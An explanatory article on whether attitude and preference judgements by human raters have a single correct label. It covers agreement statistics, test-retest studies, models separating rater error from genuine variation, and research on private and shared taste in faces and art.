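# Attitude and Preference Judgements: Genuine Variation between Raters and the Single Ground-Truth Label

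## What is a ground-truth label, and what do attitude and preference tasks measure?

Developers of AI systems often measure quality by comparing a system's output with human judgements. They ask people, called raters or annotators, to judge a set of items (comments, pictures, pairs of AI responses), and for each item they record one answer as correct, known as the ground-truth label or gold label. This procedure suits questions such as whether a picture contains a bird, but developers also use it for attitude and preference judgements. Raters make an attitude judgement when they express their evaluation of something, such as whether a comment is offensive. They make a preference judgement when they are asked which of two answers is better and say which they like more. Researchers have argued for well over a decade about whether such questions have a correct answer, or whether raters who disagree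 may all be giving sound answers.

### From five answers to one label

Suppose a developer is testing a program that flags offensive comments, and asks five raters about a comment under a news story that reads "Anyone who voted for this is a fool." Three call it offensive and two do not. The developer keeps the majority label, "offensive", and discards the individual answers. The program scores a point if it flags the comment and nothing if it doesn't. If it scores 870 points on a thousand comments, its accuracy is 87%. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, describe this "majority wins" rule as a common way to reach a single label. The main alternative they describe is harmonisation, where raters discuss their disagreements or an extra rater breaks the tie. Both methods produce a single label, and if that label is "offensive", the two raters who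 disagreed are treated as mistaken.

The procedure rests on three assumptions: the comment has a correct label, the raters are trying to report it, and a vote among them recovers it. When all three hold, voting works very well. If each rater independently gives the correct answer 70% of the time, the majority of five raters is correct about 84% of the time, and the majority of fifteen about 95%. This is Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voters who are each right more often than not. But the theorem applies only when there is a correct answer. If 60% of people find the comment offensive and 40% do not, a bigger panel only makes it more certain that "offensive" wins, and the vote measures which reaction is more common.

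Whether raters are trying to report a correct answer depends on how they interpret the question. "Is this comment offensive?" might mean "does it offend you?", "would it offend most readers?", or "does it break the site's rules?" A rater who reports a personal reaction can still make a mistake by misreading the comment or clicking the wrong button. But two careful raters can report opposite reactions without contradicting each other, because each is describing their own reaction.

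*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on data annotation, reports that raters on crowdwork platforms often describe subjective answers as unwelcome, because they can lose their payment for departing from the instructions. These raters have a reason to give the answer they think is expected instead of their own, so their agreement is weak evidence that they see the comment the same way.

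### Cohen's kappa, and why low agreement looks like bad data

The usual check on a set of labels is inter-rater agreement, meaning how far different raters give the same item the same label. The raw percentage misleads, since two people who answer at random will still agree some of the time. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a coefficient, kappa, that allows for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

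Here $A_o$ is the observed agreement, the share of items on which two raters chose the same label. $A_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Suppose two raters judge 100 comments, each calls half of them offensive, and they agree on 80. By chance, both would answer "offensive" on a quarter of the comments (0.5 × 0.5) and "not offensive" on another quarter, so $A_e$ is 0.5. Kappa is then (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, which means the raters reached 60% of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

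The correction matters most when one label is rare. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a 2008 survey by Artstein and Poesio, gives an example in which 95% of items fall into one category and 5% into another. Chance alone would then produce agreement on 90.5% of the items, so two raters who agree on 90% have done slightly worse than chance. Related coefficients such as Krippendorff's alpha work for more than two raters, even when each rater saw only some of the items. Researchers have often treated 0.67 as the lowest acceptable value, which the two raters with a kappa of 0.6 don't reach.

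Artstein and Poesio argue that low agreement counts against the data because labels can capture the truth about a set of items only if raters apply them consistently. When raters are inconsistent, either some of them are wrong or the labelling scheme does not suit the material. They compare raters to witnesses: if witnesses to an event contradict each other, outsiders will struggle to learn what happened. This reasoning is sound for events, but it overlooks a case that is common with attitude questions, in which raters disagree and are both right. Artstein and Poesio also warn against trusting high agreement too far, since two observers may share a prejudice and both be wrong.

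In practice, researchers respond to low agreement by revising their instructions. Grimmer, King and Superti (2015), in *The Unreliability of Measures of Intercoder Reliability*, describe political scientists and others who refine their coding practices until the agreement coefficient passes an arbitrary threshold, settle the remaining disagreements arbitrarily, and then ignore them in the analysis. They show that this can severely bias the resulting estimates. Their criticism applies to text coding in general, so it does not depend on any view about taste or offence.

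Developers also use human labels to train or test two kinds of model that stand in for raters. A reward model is trained on human preference judgements to give higher scores to the AI responses people preferred. Developers then use its scores to train a language model, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. An LLM judge is a language model that rates or compares outputs in place of human raters. Developers use it because it is faster and cheaper than people, and they commonly test it by counting how often its judgements match human labels. If developers keep only the majority label, the data used to train the reward model or test the judge does not distinguish a pair of responses that split the raters three to two from a pair on which everyone agreed.

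### Three kinds of task

The three assumptions are safe for some tasks and doubtful for others. To sort the tasks, Kraus and Kroll use a scale that Potter and Levine-Donnerstein proposed in 1999 for content analysis, the systematic coding of texts and broadcasts.

*Manifest content* can be observed directly, such as how many times the name "Susan" occurs in a document or how many seconds a video lasts. Someone who arrives at a different count has miscounted. *Latent pattern content* takes some interpretation, but written guidelines can define what to look for. Kraus and Kroll's example is image classification, where the guidelines may be clear but the picture may still be ambiguous enough for reasonable people to differ. *Latent projective content* requires raters to draw on their own background, experience and beliefs, as they do when they identify sexist or political language. Kraus and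 Kroll hold that no set of definitions can fix the meaning of such concepts and still match how people use them, so in their view there is no single correct label.

Attitude judgements are latent projective content almost by definition, and preference judgements mostly are too. Kraus and Kroll give "What is a good meeting summary?" as an example of a subjective task. But preferences between AI responses are often mixed. If one of two answers gives the wrong year for a battle, a rater can establish the error about as firmly as a word count. But raters have to rely on what they care about to decide how heavily that error should weigh against clearer prose.

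Kraus and Kroll repeat an example from Potter and Levine-Donnerstein of what can happen when researchers force a projective task into tight definitions. A team at UCLA sorted television programmes into categories of violence and, after much effort, reached high agreement. But the raters put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done. They had applied the scheme consistently, but it no longer matched what viewers mean by violence.

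More subjective sentences also don't always produce more disagreement. Kraus and Kroll imagine a classifier that separates evaluative religious speech from factual statements. They expect raters to agree that "Easter is a Christian holiday" is factual and that a sentence calling Indian religions the most peaceful is evaluative, though they rank the second as the most subjective of their examples. They expect disagreement over a sentence they rank between these two, which laments the misery in some men's eyes and ends with "Bless them!" These are expectations rather than results, but the distinction between subjectivity and disagreement is sound. Nearly everyone may find a particular slur offensive, but that judgement is still an attitude and not a fact about the words. A single label is harmless in such a case because the raters agree.

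Kraus and Kroll's own case study shows how far agreement on a projective task can fall below the usual standard. A technology company had to choose between two filters for a chatbot. Kraus and Kroll took 50 questions that the stricter filter blocked and the more lenient one let through, and asked 80 people whether each question called for a subjective or value-based response. They trained the participants first and excluded six others who had failed an attention check. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.21, which made the data worthless by the 0.67 rule. Kraus and Kroll instead averaged the roughly 16 answers to each question, found that most questions leaned towards "yes", and recommended the stricter filter. The low alpha is less surprising given that they had picked questions on which the filters already differed. Kraus and Kroll insist that some disagreement in subjective tasks is noise, but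 alpha does not distinguish disagreement caused by haste or confusion from settled differences between people, so separating the two requires other statistics.

### How the argument developed

Doubts about the single label took shape in computational linguistics, a field that had spent years trying to raise agreement between raters. In *Subjective Natural Language Problems*, a short opinion paper, Alm (2011) described problems, such as inferring emotion from text, in which people's answers vary with their preferences, their perception and the situation. Alm saw this variation as part of what should be studied, and suggested that "acceptable" might be a more useful standard than "right" for such tasks. An item might have several acceptable answers, though clear cases could still converge on one. The paper offers no data, and Alm posed the absence of ground truth as a question, under the heading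 "Absence of real 'ground truth'?". Alm also asked how evaluation could stay rigorous without a correct answer, and suggested using measures such as user satisfaction alongside the standard scores.

*Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) drew on experiments that the same authors had introduced two years earlier in *Crowd Truth*, in which crowd workers and medical experts marked the relation between two terms in a sentence. The task did not involve personal taste, but annotators still disagreed. When a sentence linked a contrast agent to a disease in patients with kidney failure, some annotators chose "cause" and others "side effect", and most experts could not tell which was right. The experts agreed with one another on only 30% of sentences. *Truth Is a Lie* lists seven "myths" of annotation, including that every item has one correct interpretation and that disagreement is bad.

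They also supplied a working alternative, in which about 15 people judge each sentence and the researchers keep the count of votes for every relation. They give sentences with scattered votes less weight when training or scoring a system, and they screen out workers who persistently disagree with everyone. Their results are evidence that disagreement carries information about the item. Their broader thesis, that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative", goes much further than that evidence, and on one of their sentences all 13 workers chose the same relation. The ambiguous sentences better support the narrower claim that some items lack a single reading.

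By 2021 several groups were training systems on the full spread of raters' answers. Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* that researchers still largely scored these systems by accuracy against one label per item. Massimo Poesio, who co-wrote the 2008 survey on agreement, was a co-author. The paper traces disagreement to differences between individuals, ambiguity in the item, and the context in which a rater answers. Basile and colleagues argue that individual differences stay fairly small on matters of fact and grow quickly once opinions and values come in. Some of the variation due to context, such as attention slips, is not worth preserving. The paper moved the dispute from how to train a system to how to score one, and proposed, among other things, comparing a system's output with the whole distribution of answers.

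A year later, Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, proposed the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between raters' labels, and distinguished these from errors such as slips of attention. Plank avoided the word "disagreement" because it implies that the views involved cannot all hold. The term covers findings previously described under many names, from "hard cases" in grammar to "human uncertainty" in computer vision. Plank also considered the effects of this variation on data collection, training and evaluation together, and compiled a list of public datasets that keep each rater's answer. Plank accepts that a single label makes sense where people largely agree, as on whether "learn" is a verb, but notes that it often fails on a question such as "Is this comment toxic?"

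Researchers have changed their vocabulary more than their practice. Munir and colleagues reviewed 346 papers from 2020 to 2025 and still describe the single truth as the prevailing approach. They selected papers in which annotation was a substantial part of the work, so the review cannot show how common the approach is across machine learning as a whole. Their strongest criticism is that statistical methods for cleaning labels wrongly treat cultural differences as random error. To test this, researchers need a way to tell the two apart, which Plank had already listed as an unsolved problem.

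## How can genuine variation be told apart from error?

Two groups of ten raters could each give six yeses and four noes when asked whether a comment is offensive, but for different reasons. In the first group, six people always say yes and four always say no. In the second, nobody has a view, and each person answers at random, saying yes 60% of the time. A researcher who sees one round of answers to one comment cannot tell which group gave them.

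Asking everyone the same question again separates the groups. People in the settled group repeat their answers 100% of the time. In the random group, a rater says yes twice with probability 0.6² and no twice with probability 0.4², so the two answers match 0.36 + 0.16 = 52% of the time. Test-retest consistency is how often a rater gives the same item the same label on two occasions.

Test-retest consistency is most informative when compared with inter-rater agreement. When the settled group splits six to four, only 21 of the 45 pairs of raters agree (47%), although every rater repeats their own earlier answer. In the random group, raters agree with each other and with their own earlier answers equally often, 52% of the time. Low agreement between raters is therefore evidence of genuine variation only if raters are clearly more consistent with themselves than with each other.

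Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) built a method on this idea in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*. They define a rater's primary label as the answer the rater would give most often if asked about the same item repeatedly, then estimate the chance that any single answer differs from it. Many existing datasets allow this because their designers repeated some questions to check that raters were paying attention. They also cite work from 1946 showing that, for qualitative data, researchers need a retest to put an upper limit on a group's level of agreement.

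### What happens when researchers ask twice

Researchers rarely check whether raters give the same answers when asked the same questions again. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of computational linguistics, and found that 56 of its more than 80,000 papers reported this test-retest consistency. More than half of the 56 were about machine translation, and only one was about abusive language. Where the interval was clear, most researchers had repeated the questions within a single session, when raters could remember their earlier answers.

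Abercrombie and colleagues then ran their own retest with a two-week gap. Sixteen crowdworkers labelled 50 items in each of four tasks. The researchers chose items on which earlier raters had disagreed. The two social tasks were spotting offensive language and judging sentiment. The two linguistic tasks were deciding whether one sentence follows from another (entailment) and whether an expression refers to anything (anaphora).

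| Task | Agreement between raters | Agreement with own earlier answer |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Entailment | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Anaphora | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| All four | 66.7% | 74.2% |

Raters contradicted themselves about a quarter of the time. This inconsistency accounts for most of the disagreement about the offensive comments. If everyone had held the same underlying view of each comment and had wavered equally, raters would have disagreed with each other as often as with themselves, on about 26% of comparisons. They actually disagreed on 32%, so only the remaining six points must come from stable differences between people. That is a small share for a task that researchers often treat as a standard case of differing perspectives. But the sample was small, people may waver more on contested items, and some of the crowdworkers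 may have been inattentive.

The gap between the two kinds of agreement was widest, at 14 points, for entailment, which sounds like a more objective task. Stable differences between raters evidently occur outside attitude judgements too.

Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to diagnose individual items by measuring agreement between raters and consistency within each rater. Low agreement with high consistency would indicate differing perspectives, while low values on both would indicate an ambiguous item, a difficult one or poor work. To check this, two researchers classified the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their classifications were not significantly related to the measurements. This was a weak test because the two researchers hardly agreed with each other, with kappa ranging from 0.02 to 0.47 across the four tasks.

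People's preference judgements also change when they are asked again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people chose between two AI responses, and ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. People were less consistent when they had first called a response only "slightly better", so the study tested its models only on the "much better" judgements.

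Raters who change an answer aren't always being careless. They may have had no settled view to begin with (a non-attitude), or may have learned something in between. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports a study in which two raters scored 250 texts for subjectivity a second time. Their second-round scores had a correlation of 0.678 with each other, higher than the correlation between either rater's own first and second scores. The raters may have come to share an understanding of the scale. Part of the change may also be a statistical artefact, since the researchers had included texts on which the raters started far apart. Extreme gaps are partly due to chance, so they usually shrink when measured again.

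Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, found a pattern in one expert's inconsistent labelling. The expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and named the function of each, such as "negotiation" or "return", then repeated the work at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The segment boundaries were fairly stable (kappa between 0.47 and 0.73), but the labels were not (0.17 to 0.29). The expert had designed the labels, so unfamiliarity cannot explain the changes. In two of the myths, the expert often assigned the same function one step earlier or later than before. One expert's results can't show how people in general behave, but they suggest that a low retest score may reflect a hard choice between neighbouring labels as well as random answering.

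Researchers can look for stable differences between raters without a second round. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) had each participant rate 30 emotional scenarios on 17 dimensions, then split each person's scenarios into two random halves and checked whether the person departed from the consensus in the same way in both. People did, and the paper concludes that the variation is "largely structured rather than noise". The method can show that someone habitually gives high ratings for a dimension such as unpleasantness. But because it averages over scenarios, it can't show whether that person would repeat an unusual answer to one scenario.

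### Different perceptions or different thresholds

Suppose that two raters disagree and both repeat their answers. They may still agree about how insulting the comment is, and differ only in how insulting a comment must be before they call it offensive. Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2023), in *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error*, set out a simple model of this. An item has many observable features, $X_k$, such as the number of swear words. Each rater gives each feature a personal weight, $\omega_k$, and the weighted sum is the strength of the quality as that rater perceives it:

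$$\theta = \sum_k X_k\,\omega_k$$

A rater says yes if $\theta$ is above their personal threshold. Narimanzadeh and colleagues call differences in the weights "definitional" subjectivity, because raters differ about what counts as offensive. Differences in the threshold are a form of "translational" subjectivity, which arises when raters turn a perception into an answer.

Suppose three raters are asked whether the comment "Anyone who voted for this is a fool" is offensive, and that perceived offensiveness is measured from 0 to 10. Ana perceives a 6 and has a threshold of 5, so she says yes. Ben also perceives a 6, but his threshold is 7, so he says no. Carla has the same threshold as Ana but perceives only a 3, because insults to large groups of people don't strike her as serious, so she also says no. Ben and Carla give the same label for different reasons, and repeating the yes/no question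 would not reveal this, however many times it was asked.

Comparisons can separate differences in raters' thresholds from differences in how they weigh a comment's features. If a researcher asks which of two comments is more offensive, the threshold doesn't matter, because each rater only has to put two perceptions in order. Ana and Ben will choose the same comment if they perceive both comments the same way. If raters consistently disagree about comparisons, they must be weighing the features differently. Preference judgements between two AI responses are already comparisons, so a rater's general strictness doesn't affect which response wins, though it may affect whether the rater calls the winner "much" or "slightly" better. The model also includes a minimum difference below which a rater cannot reliably order two items, which fits the unstable "slightly better" choices in the three-day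 retest.

The evidence that comparisons work better comes from a simulation of 100 raters and 512 items. Their advantage over majority voting grew as the raters' thresholds became more varied. The simulation treats the population's average perception as the truth and keeps each rater's perception of an item fixed. Apart from spammers, who answer at random, the simulated raters would therefore give the same answers if asked again. Real raters sometimes change their answers, so the model needs an additional term for momentary noise.

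*Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) reports that a new rater marked 66.7% of items as stigmatising, while two experienced raters marked 30.0% and 24.7%. The raters probably had different thresholds. If that were the only difference, the new rater would have marked every item that the others marked, and AC1, a chance-corrected agreement coefficient similar to kappa, would have been about 0.27 with one experienced rater and 0.17 with the other. The actual values were 0.08 and 0.11, so the raters must also have perceived some items differently or answered some of them inconsistently.

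### A model with a term for each source

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, combine these sources of variation in one framework. They start from the way that survey researchers treat an answer, as a true value plus an error. Someone who watches three hours of television a day may report two hours on one occasion and four on another. In labelling, the true value belongs to the item instead of the person who answers:

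$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \epsilon_{ijt}$$

Here $Y_{ijt}$ is the label that rater $i$ gives item $j$ on occasion $t$, $\mu_j$ is the one true label of the item, and $\epsilon_{ijt}$ is the error. This is the assumption behind a ground-truth label. Chew and colleagues then divide the error into three parts:

$$\epsilon_{ijt} = \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

The term $\beta_j$ is the difficulty of the item, which affects every rater. In the paper's example, the comment "Oh, that's just perfect" may or may not be sarcastic, so two raters each change their minds about it. The term $\rho_i$ is a rater's stable tendency across items. The example here is a rater who regards sarcasm as offensive and keeps failing to notice it in comments such as "Whatever you say, boss." The last term, $\sigma_{ijt}$, is momentary noise, such as a slip by a tired rater who would normally answer differently.

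To allow for human label variation, they replace the single truth with a truth for each rater and item:

$$\mu_{ij} = \mu_j + \delta_{ij}$$

The new term, $\delta_{ij}$, is the stable difference between rater $i$'s view of the item and the shared view. For example, one rater might always find "You're being ridiculous" offensive while another never does, and both stand by their answers. If $\delta_{ij}$ is zero for everyone, the model returns to a single truth. Because labels are categories and not quantities, Chew and colleagues use the terms to raise or lower the probability of each answer rather than simply adding them up to get a label.

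A retest can expose momentary noise, but it cannot separate $\rho_i$ from $\delta_{ij}$, because a rater who always misses sarcasm and a rater who is never offended by "You're being ridiculous" will both give the same answers again. Chew and colleagues distinguish them by whether they would still endorse their answers on review, which only the rater with a genuinely different view would do. The boundary is still blurred, because they describe general strictness as a rater tendency but explain the disagreement over "You're being ridiculous" by different thresholds for offence. Whether to treat a strict rater as biased or as merely having high standards depends partly on what the labels are for.

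### Testing the model on VariErr

Few datasets include a review of this kind. Chew and colleagues used one from *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), built to separate errors from defensible variation. Its task is natural language inference, in which a rater decides whether a second statement follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. Three master's students and the paper's first author labelled 500 items and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, which produced 1,933 pairs of label and explanation. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the pairs, including their own, without names and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label.

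In one item, the premise is that newspapers may charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for each preprint, and the statement to be judged against it is that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two raters answered "neither", because the premise gives only the lowest price. A third chose "contradicts", reasoning that 5 or 6 cents is not $5, and the fourth chose "follows". On review, the third and fourth raters each rejected their own explanation. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error when nobody who gave it still endorses any of their own explanations for it, so only "neither" remained. But two of the other raters accepted the explanation for "contradicts", so a researcher who relied on other raters' verdicts would have kept that label as genuine variation.

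When raters reviewed their own explanations, they stood by 88.57% of them. Removing the explanations they rejected raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50, so some of the original disagreement was error. But items still had an average of 1.5 different labels, so much of the disagreement was not error. The items came from a collection of known disagreements, so these rates would not hold for inference questions in general. The raters also read each other's reasoning before reviewing their own, so some may have changed their minds because of a good argument rather than because they noticed a mistake.

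Chew and colleagues used these reviews to test whether the task behaves as if it has one truth or several. Their diagnostic predicts whether a judge will accept a labeller's explanation. Both words refer to the same four people: a rater is a labeller when writing an explanation and a judge when reviewing one. The model has a term for the item, the judge, the labeller, and the particular pair of labeller and judge:

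$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{accept}) = \alpha + u_{\text{item}} + u_{\text{judge}} + u_{\text{labeller}} + u_{\text{pair}}$$

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, and $\alpha$ sets the average. The model estimates a variance for each $u$. The judge variance, for example, is large when some judges accept many more explanations than others. If there is a single truth, the item variance should far exceed the other three, because raters disagree mainly where an item is hard. If each rater has a separate truth, the labeller and pair variances should far exceed the item variance, because certain people regularly accept or reject each other's reasoning.

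Chew and colleagues fitted the model to 7,710 reviews. A typical explanation had about a 91% chance of acceptance. For each source of variance, the last column below gives the chance of acceptance when that source is one standard deviation less favourable than average.

| Source | Variance | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.94 | 78% |
| Judge | 1.16 | 76% |
| Labeller | 0.02 | 89% |
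| Labeller-judge pair | 0.23 | 86% |

They conclude that separate truths describe the task better, but their own criterion doesn't support this. For separate truths, the item variance should be much smaller than both the pair variance and the labeller variance, but it is about four times the pair variance and 47 times the labeller variance. The figures don't fit a single truth either, because the judge variance is slightly larger than the item variance. The result is therefore mixed by this criterion, and Chew and colleagues expect mixed results to be common in practice.

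Their conclusion depends heavily on the judge variance, which they interpret as a sign of enduring individual stances. But this variance measures how much the judges differ in how readily they accept explanations in general. This looks like what Narimanzadeh and colleagues call a difference in thresholds, and judges could differ in this way while agreeing completely about which explanations are better. The estimate is also imprecise because there were only four judges. Even if researchers could measure each judge's strictness exactly, the variance in the wider population could plausibly be anything from a third of the estimate to about fourteen times the estimate.

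The pair variance is more relevant, but it has problems of its own. Four of the 16 pairs consist of a rater reviewing their own explanations, so a tendency to approve of one's own work would raise it. It is also an average over items. A personal view of one particular item, which is what $\delta_{ij}$ stands for, would appear as an interaction between judge and item, and the diagnostic has no such term. (The beholder index, a measure from research on taste, does isolate this kind of personal variation.)

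A separate analysis seems to support Chew and colleagues more strongly. They counted an answer as an error only if the rater who gave it later rejected it, and found a large variance between raters (1.41) and almost none between items. But because raters were judging their own answers, the result may again reflect how strict each person was as a reviewer. Raters were also less likely to reject their own answers on ambiguous items, as one would expect if people hold different but defensible views. However, an item counted as ambiguous if raters accepted more than one label for it. A rater who stands by an unusual label can therefore make an item ambiguous, so the association partly follows from the definition.

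The analysis also doesn't measure momentary noise. The two "trials" in one of the models are two ways of scoring the same answer as right or wrong, not answers from two occasions. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that particular raters could agree regularly because they share a habit, such as relying too much on the words that two sentences have in common. They describe such patterns as "evidence toward, not a proof of" human label variation. The task is inference, so the results show that stable differences between raters can arise in a task that isn't about taste or values, but they don't estimate how large those differences are for attitudes.

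Another approach looks for variation between groups. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a statistical model that estimates each rater's competence and infers a separate label for each subgroup of raters. In tests on artificial data, it recovered the subgroups' different labels and still identified raters who were answering at random. The model depends on choosing relevant groups, because a rater who consistently disagrees with their own group may be judged incompetent.

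### Why consistent answers can still be wrong

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, approach the problem from the side of practice. They reviewed 132 publications, interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation projects, and identified five sources of trouble, each of which needs its own response:

- **Error:** the rater did not follow the instructions, perhaps out of tiredness. The team can retrain raters, give them feedback or exclude them.
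- **Ambiguity:** the instructions don't say enough to settle the answer. The team should rewrite them or change the categories.
- **Impossibility:** the item itself doesn't contain enough information, as when raters see a reply without the post that it answers. The team can process the data again or drop the item.
- **Subjectivity:** the answer depends on the rater's values, beliefs or assumptions. Harvey and colleagues again suggest better instructions or categories.
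- **Identity:** the wrong kind of rater gave the answer, for example an AI system in a task meant to collect human preferences. The team should remove those raters.

Tightening the instructions to reduce subjectivity makes sense if a team wants to know whether a comment breaks a written rule, but it may remove real differences between raters that the team needs to measure if it wants to know what people find offensive.

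A retest helps to identify careless errors, because raters are unlikely to repeat them. It is much less useful for detecting errors caused by ambiguous instructions. If one rater reports a personal reaction and another applies the site's rules, both may give the same answers again. Their disagreement will then look like a settled difference in attitude, although they are answering different questions. To detect this, researchers have to ask raters how they understood the question, or collect explanations for their answers, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues did.

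Consistency doesn't prove that labels reflect a human opinion either. When Shvets gave the Sumerian myths to three families of language models, they reproduced their own labels much better than the expert did, with kappas of 0.50 to 0.85. The comparison favours the models because they repeated the task almost at once, while the expert waited weeks or months. Still, a worker who passes every question to a chatbot could do well on a retest.

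Very few of the people Harvey and colleagues interviewed had measured test-retest consistency, and one doubted that anyone ever had. There is no agreed interval between the two rounds of rating. If it is too short, raters remember their answers, and if it is too long, their opinions may have changed. Teams often treat inter-rater agreement as their main sign of quality. Zhang and colleagues (2025), cited by Harvey and colleagues, found that managers often treated low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of raters, even where the instructions or the items were the more likely cause.

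## How much of a taste judgement is personal and stable?

Psychologists who study beauty have long averaged ratings and reported that people agree. Hönekopp (2006), in *Once More*, argued that research on facial attractiveness could not support this claim because most studies had asked each person to rate each face only once. Hönekopp therefore asked people to rate the same faces twice and calculated how much of the repeatable variation was personal.

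### The beholder index

Hönekopp defines private taste as the standards of one person that produce repeatable disagreement with everybody else. Suppose three faces, Peter, Paul and Mary, have average ratings of 3, 4 and 5. Anne rates them 3, 4 and 7 on two separate occasions. She finds Mary more attractive than most people do, and the repeated 7 makes a slip unlikely. Jessica rates them 1, 2 and 3 both times. She ranks the faces in the usual order but rates each one two points below its average. Either she finds all three less attractive than other people do, or she just uses the low end of the scale.

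With two rounds of ratings, a researcher can divide the variation into four main parts, called variance components:

- **Item:** some faces receive higher ratings than others from people in general. This is shared taste.
- **Rater-by-item:** some people repeatedly rate particular faces higher or lower than their own general level and the face's average would predict, as Anne does with Mary. This is private taste.
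- **Rater:** some people, like Jessica, give lower ratings to everything.
- **Error:** people change their ratings from one session to the next.

The rater-by-item component corresponds to the stable personal difference, $\delta_{ij}$, in Chew and colleagues' model of labelling. Hönekopp's beholder index is the private share of the variation that people repeat. Because nobody knows how to interpret Jessica's ratings, it has two versions:

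$$bi_1 = \frac{V_{\text{rater-by-item}}}{V_{\text{rater-by-item}} + V_{\text{item}}}$$

$$bi_2 = \frac{V_{\text{rater-by-item}} + V_{\text{rater}}}{V_{\text{rater-by-item}} + V_{\text{rater}} + V_{\text{item}}}$$

The first version of the index excludes a rater's general generosity or harshness, treating it as a habit of scale use. The second counts it as private taste. Both exclude error, so an index of 0.5 means that half of the repeatable variation is private, not half of all variation.

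About half of stable taste in faces was private in each of Hönekopp's three experiments. In the first, about 30 people in Germany rated 77 faces on a seven-point scale, then rated them again a week later. The item component was 0.721 and the rater-by-item component 0.694, so the first index, the rater-by-item share of their sum, was 0.49. Counting the rater component of 0.267 as private taste too gives a second index of 0.57. The second experiment used Asian, Black and white faces and raters to bring out private taste, but the indices rose only to 0.56 and 0.65. In the third, 100 students rated 54 faces, and the indices were 0.44 and 0.57.

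Hönekopp also found some evidence that harsh raters like Jessica really find faces less attractive. People looked longer at faces with high average ratings, and people who gave higher ratings overall tended to look longer too. But this second relationship was weak, with correlations of 0.23 to 0.31, and viewing time can vary between people for many other reasons. The true value probably lies between the two indices.

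A twin study reported in Neuroscience News' *Why Beauty Really is in the Eye of the Beholder* also estimated that people's preferences for faces agree about 50%. Even identical twins disagreed, and the researchers attributed most of the differences to experiences unique to each person.

### Abstract paintings and faces

Faces may be a special case, since everyone has seen thousands of them. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) applied Hönekopp's method to abstract art as well as faces. They showed 95 women, mostly psychology students in Vienna with little knowledge of art, 100 abstract paintings and 100 men's faces, which they had chosen with the help of earlier tests to vary in appeal. The women first viewed each set quickly to get a sense of its range, then rated every picture from 1 to 7. They repeated the procedure a week later.

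About half of the women rated the pictures according to their own taste. The others had to ignore their own taste and judge how much people in general would like each painting or how attractive people would find each face. The table gives the main variance components for both groups, leaving out the small effects that involve the session.

| | Artworks, own taste | Artworks, others' taste | Faces, own taste | Faces, others' taste |
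|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.460 | 0.453 | 1.179 | 1.432 |
| Rater-by-item | 1.342 | 0.967 | 0.677 | 0.543 |
| Rater | 0.380 | 0.273 | 0.260 | 0.173 |
| Error | 0.653 | 0.789 | 0.480 | 0.553 |
| First index | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Second index | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.33 |

For artworks rated by personal taste, the first index is 1.342 / (1.342 + 0.460) = 0.74. For faces it is 0.36. The same women used the same scale a week apart, and the private share was about twice as large for abstract paintings as for faces. Error was a similar share of the total for artworks (23%) and faces (18%), so the difference was not simply due to more careless answers about art.

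The private share fell for both faces and artworks when women judged what others would like, but for different reasons. With faces, the item component grew from 1.179 to 1.432, as expected if the women knew of a common standard and applied it. With artworks, the item component hardly changed. The private share fell only because the women differed less from one another in repeatable ways, and their answers also became less consistent. Leder and colleagues conclude that people have only a weak idea of what others like in abstract art.

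When one group rated faces by their own taste and another predicted other people's taste, the two groups' average ratings had a correlation of 0.98, so the two questions produced almost the same ranking. For artworks the correlation was only 0.64. In both cases, the women asked about other people's taste predicted higher ratings than the own-taste group gave, by 0.7 points for artworks and 0.8 for faces. A researcher who wants to know what people like therefore can't safely replace "do you like this?" with "would most people like this?"

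The others'-taste group also shows that stable answers can be wrong. What people in general like is a matter of fact, even if it is hard to find out, yet 68% of the stable variation in this group's answers about artworks was personal. These women held lasting but different beliefs about the same fact, so at least some of them must have been mistaken.

### Why a reliable average can describe few people

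The women in Leder and colleagues' study agreed very little about the paintings, with an average correlation of about 0.2 between any two women's ratings. Yet the paintings' average ratings had a reliability of 0.92 by Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that face researchers had often cited as proof of shared taste. If a second group of the same size rated the paintings, its averages should therefore correlate at about 0.92 with the first group's.

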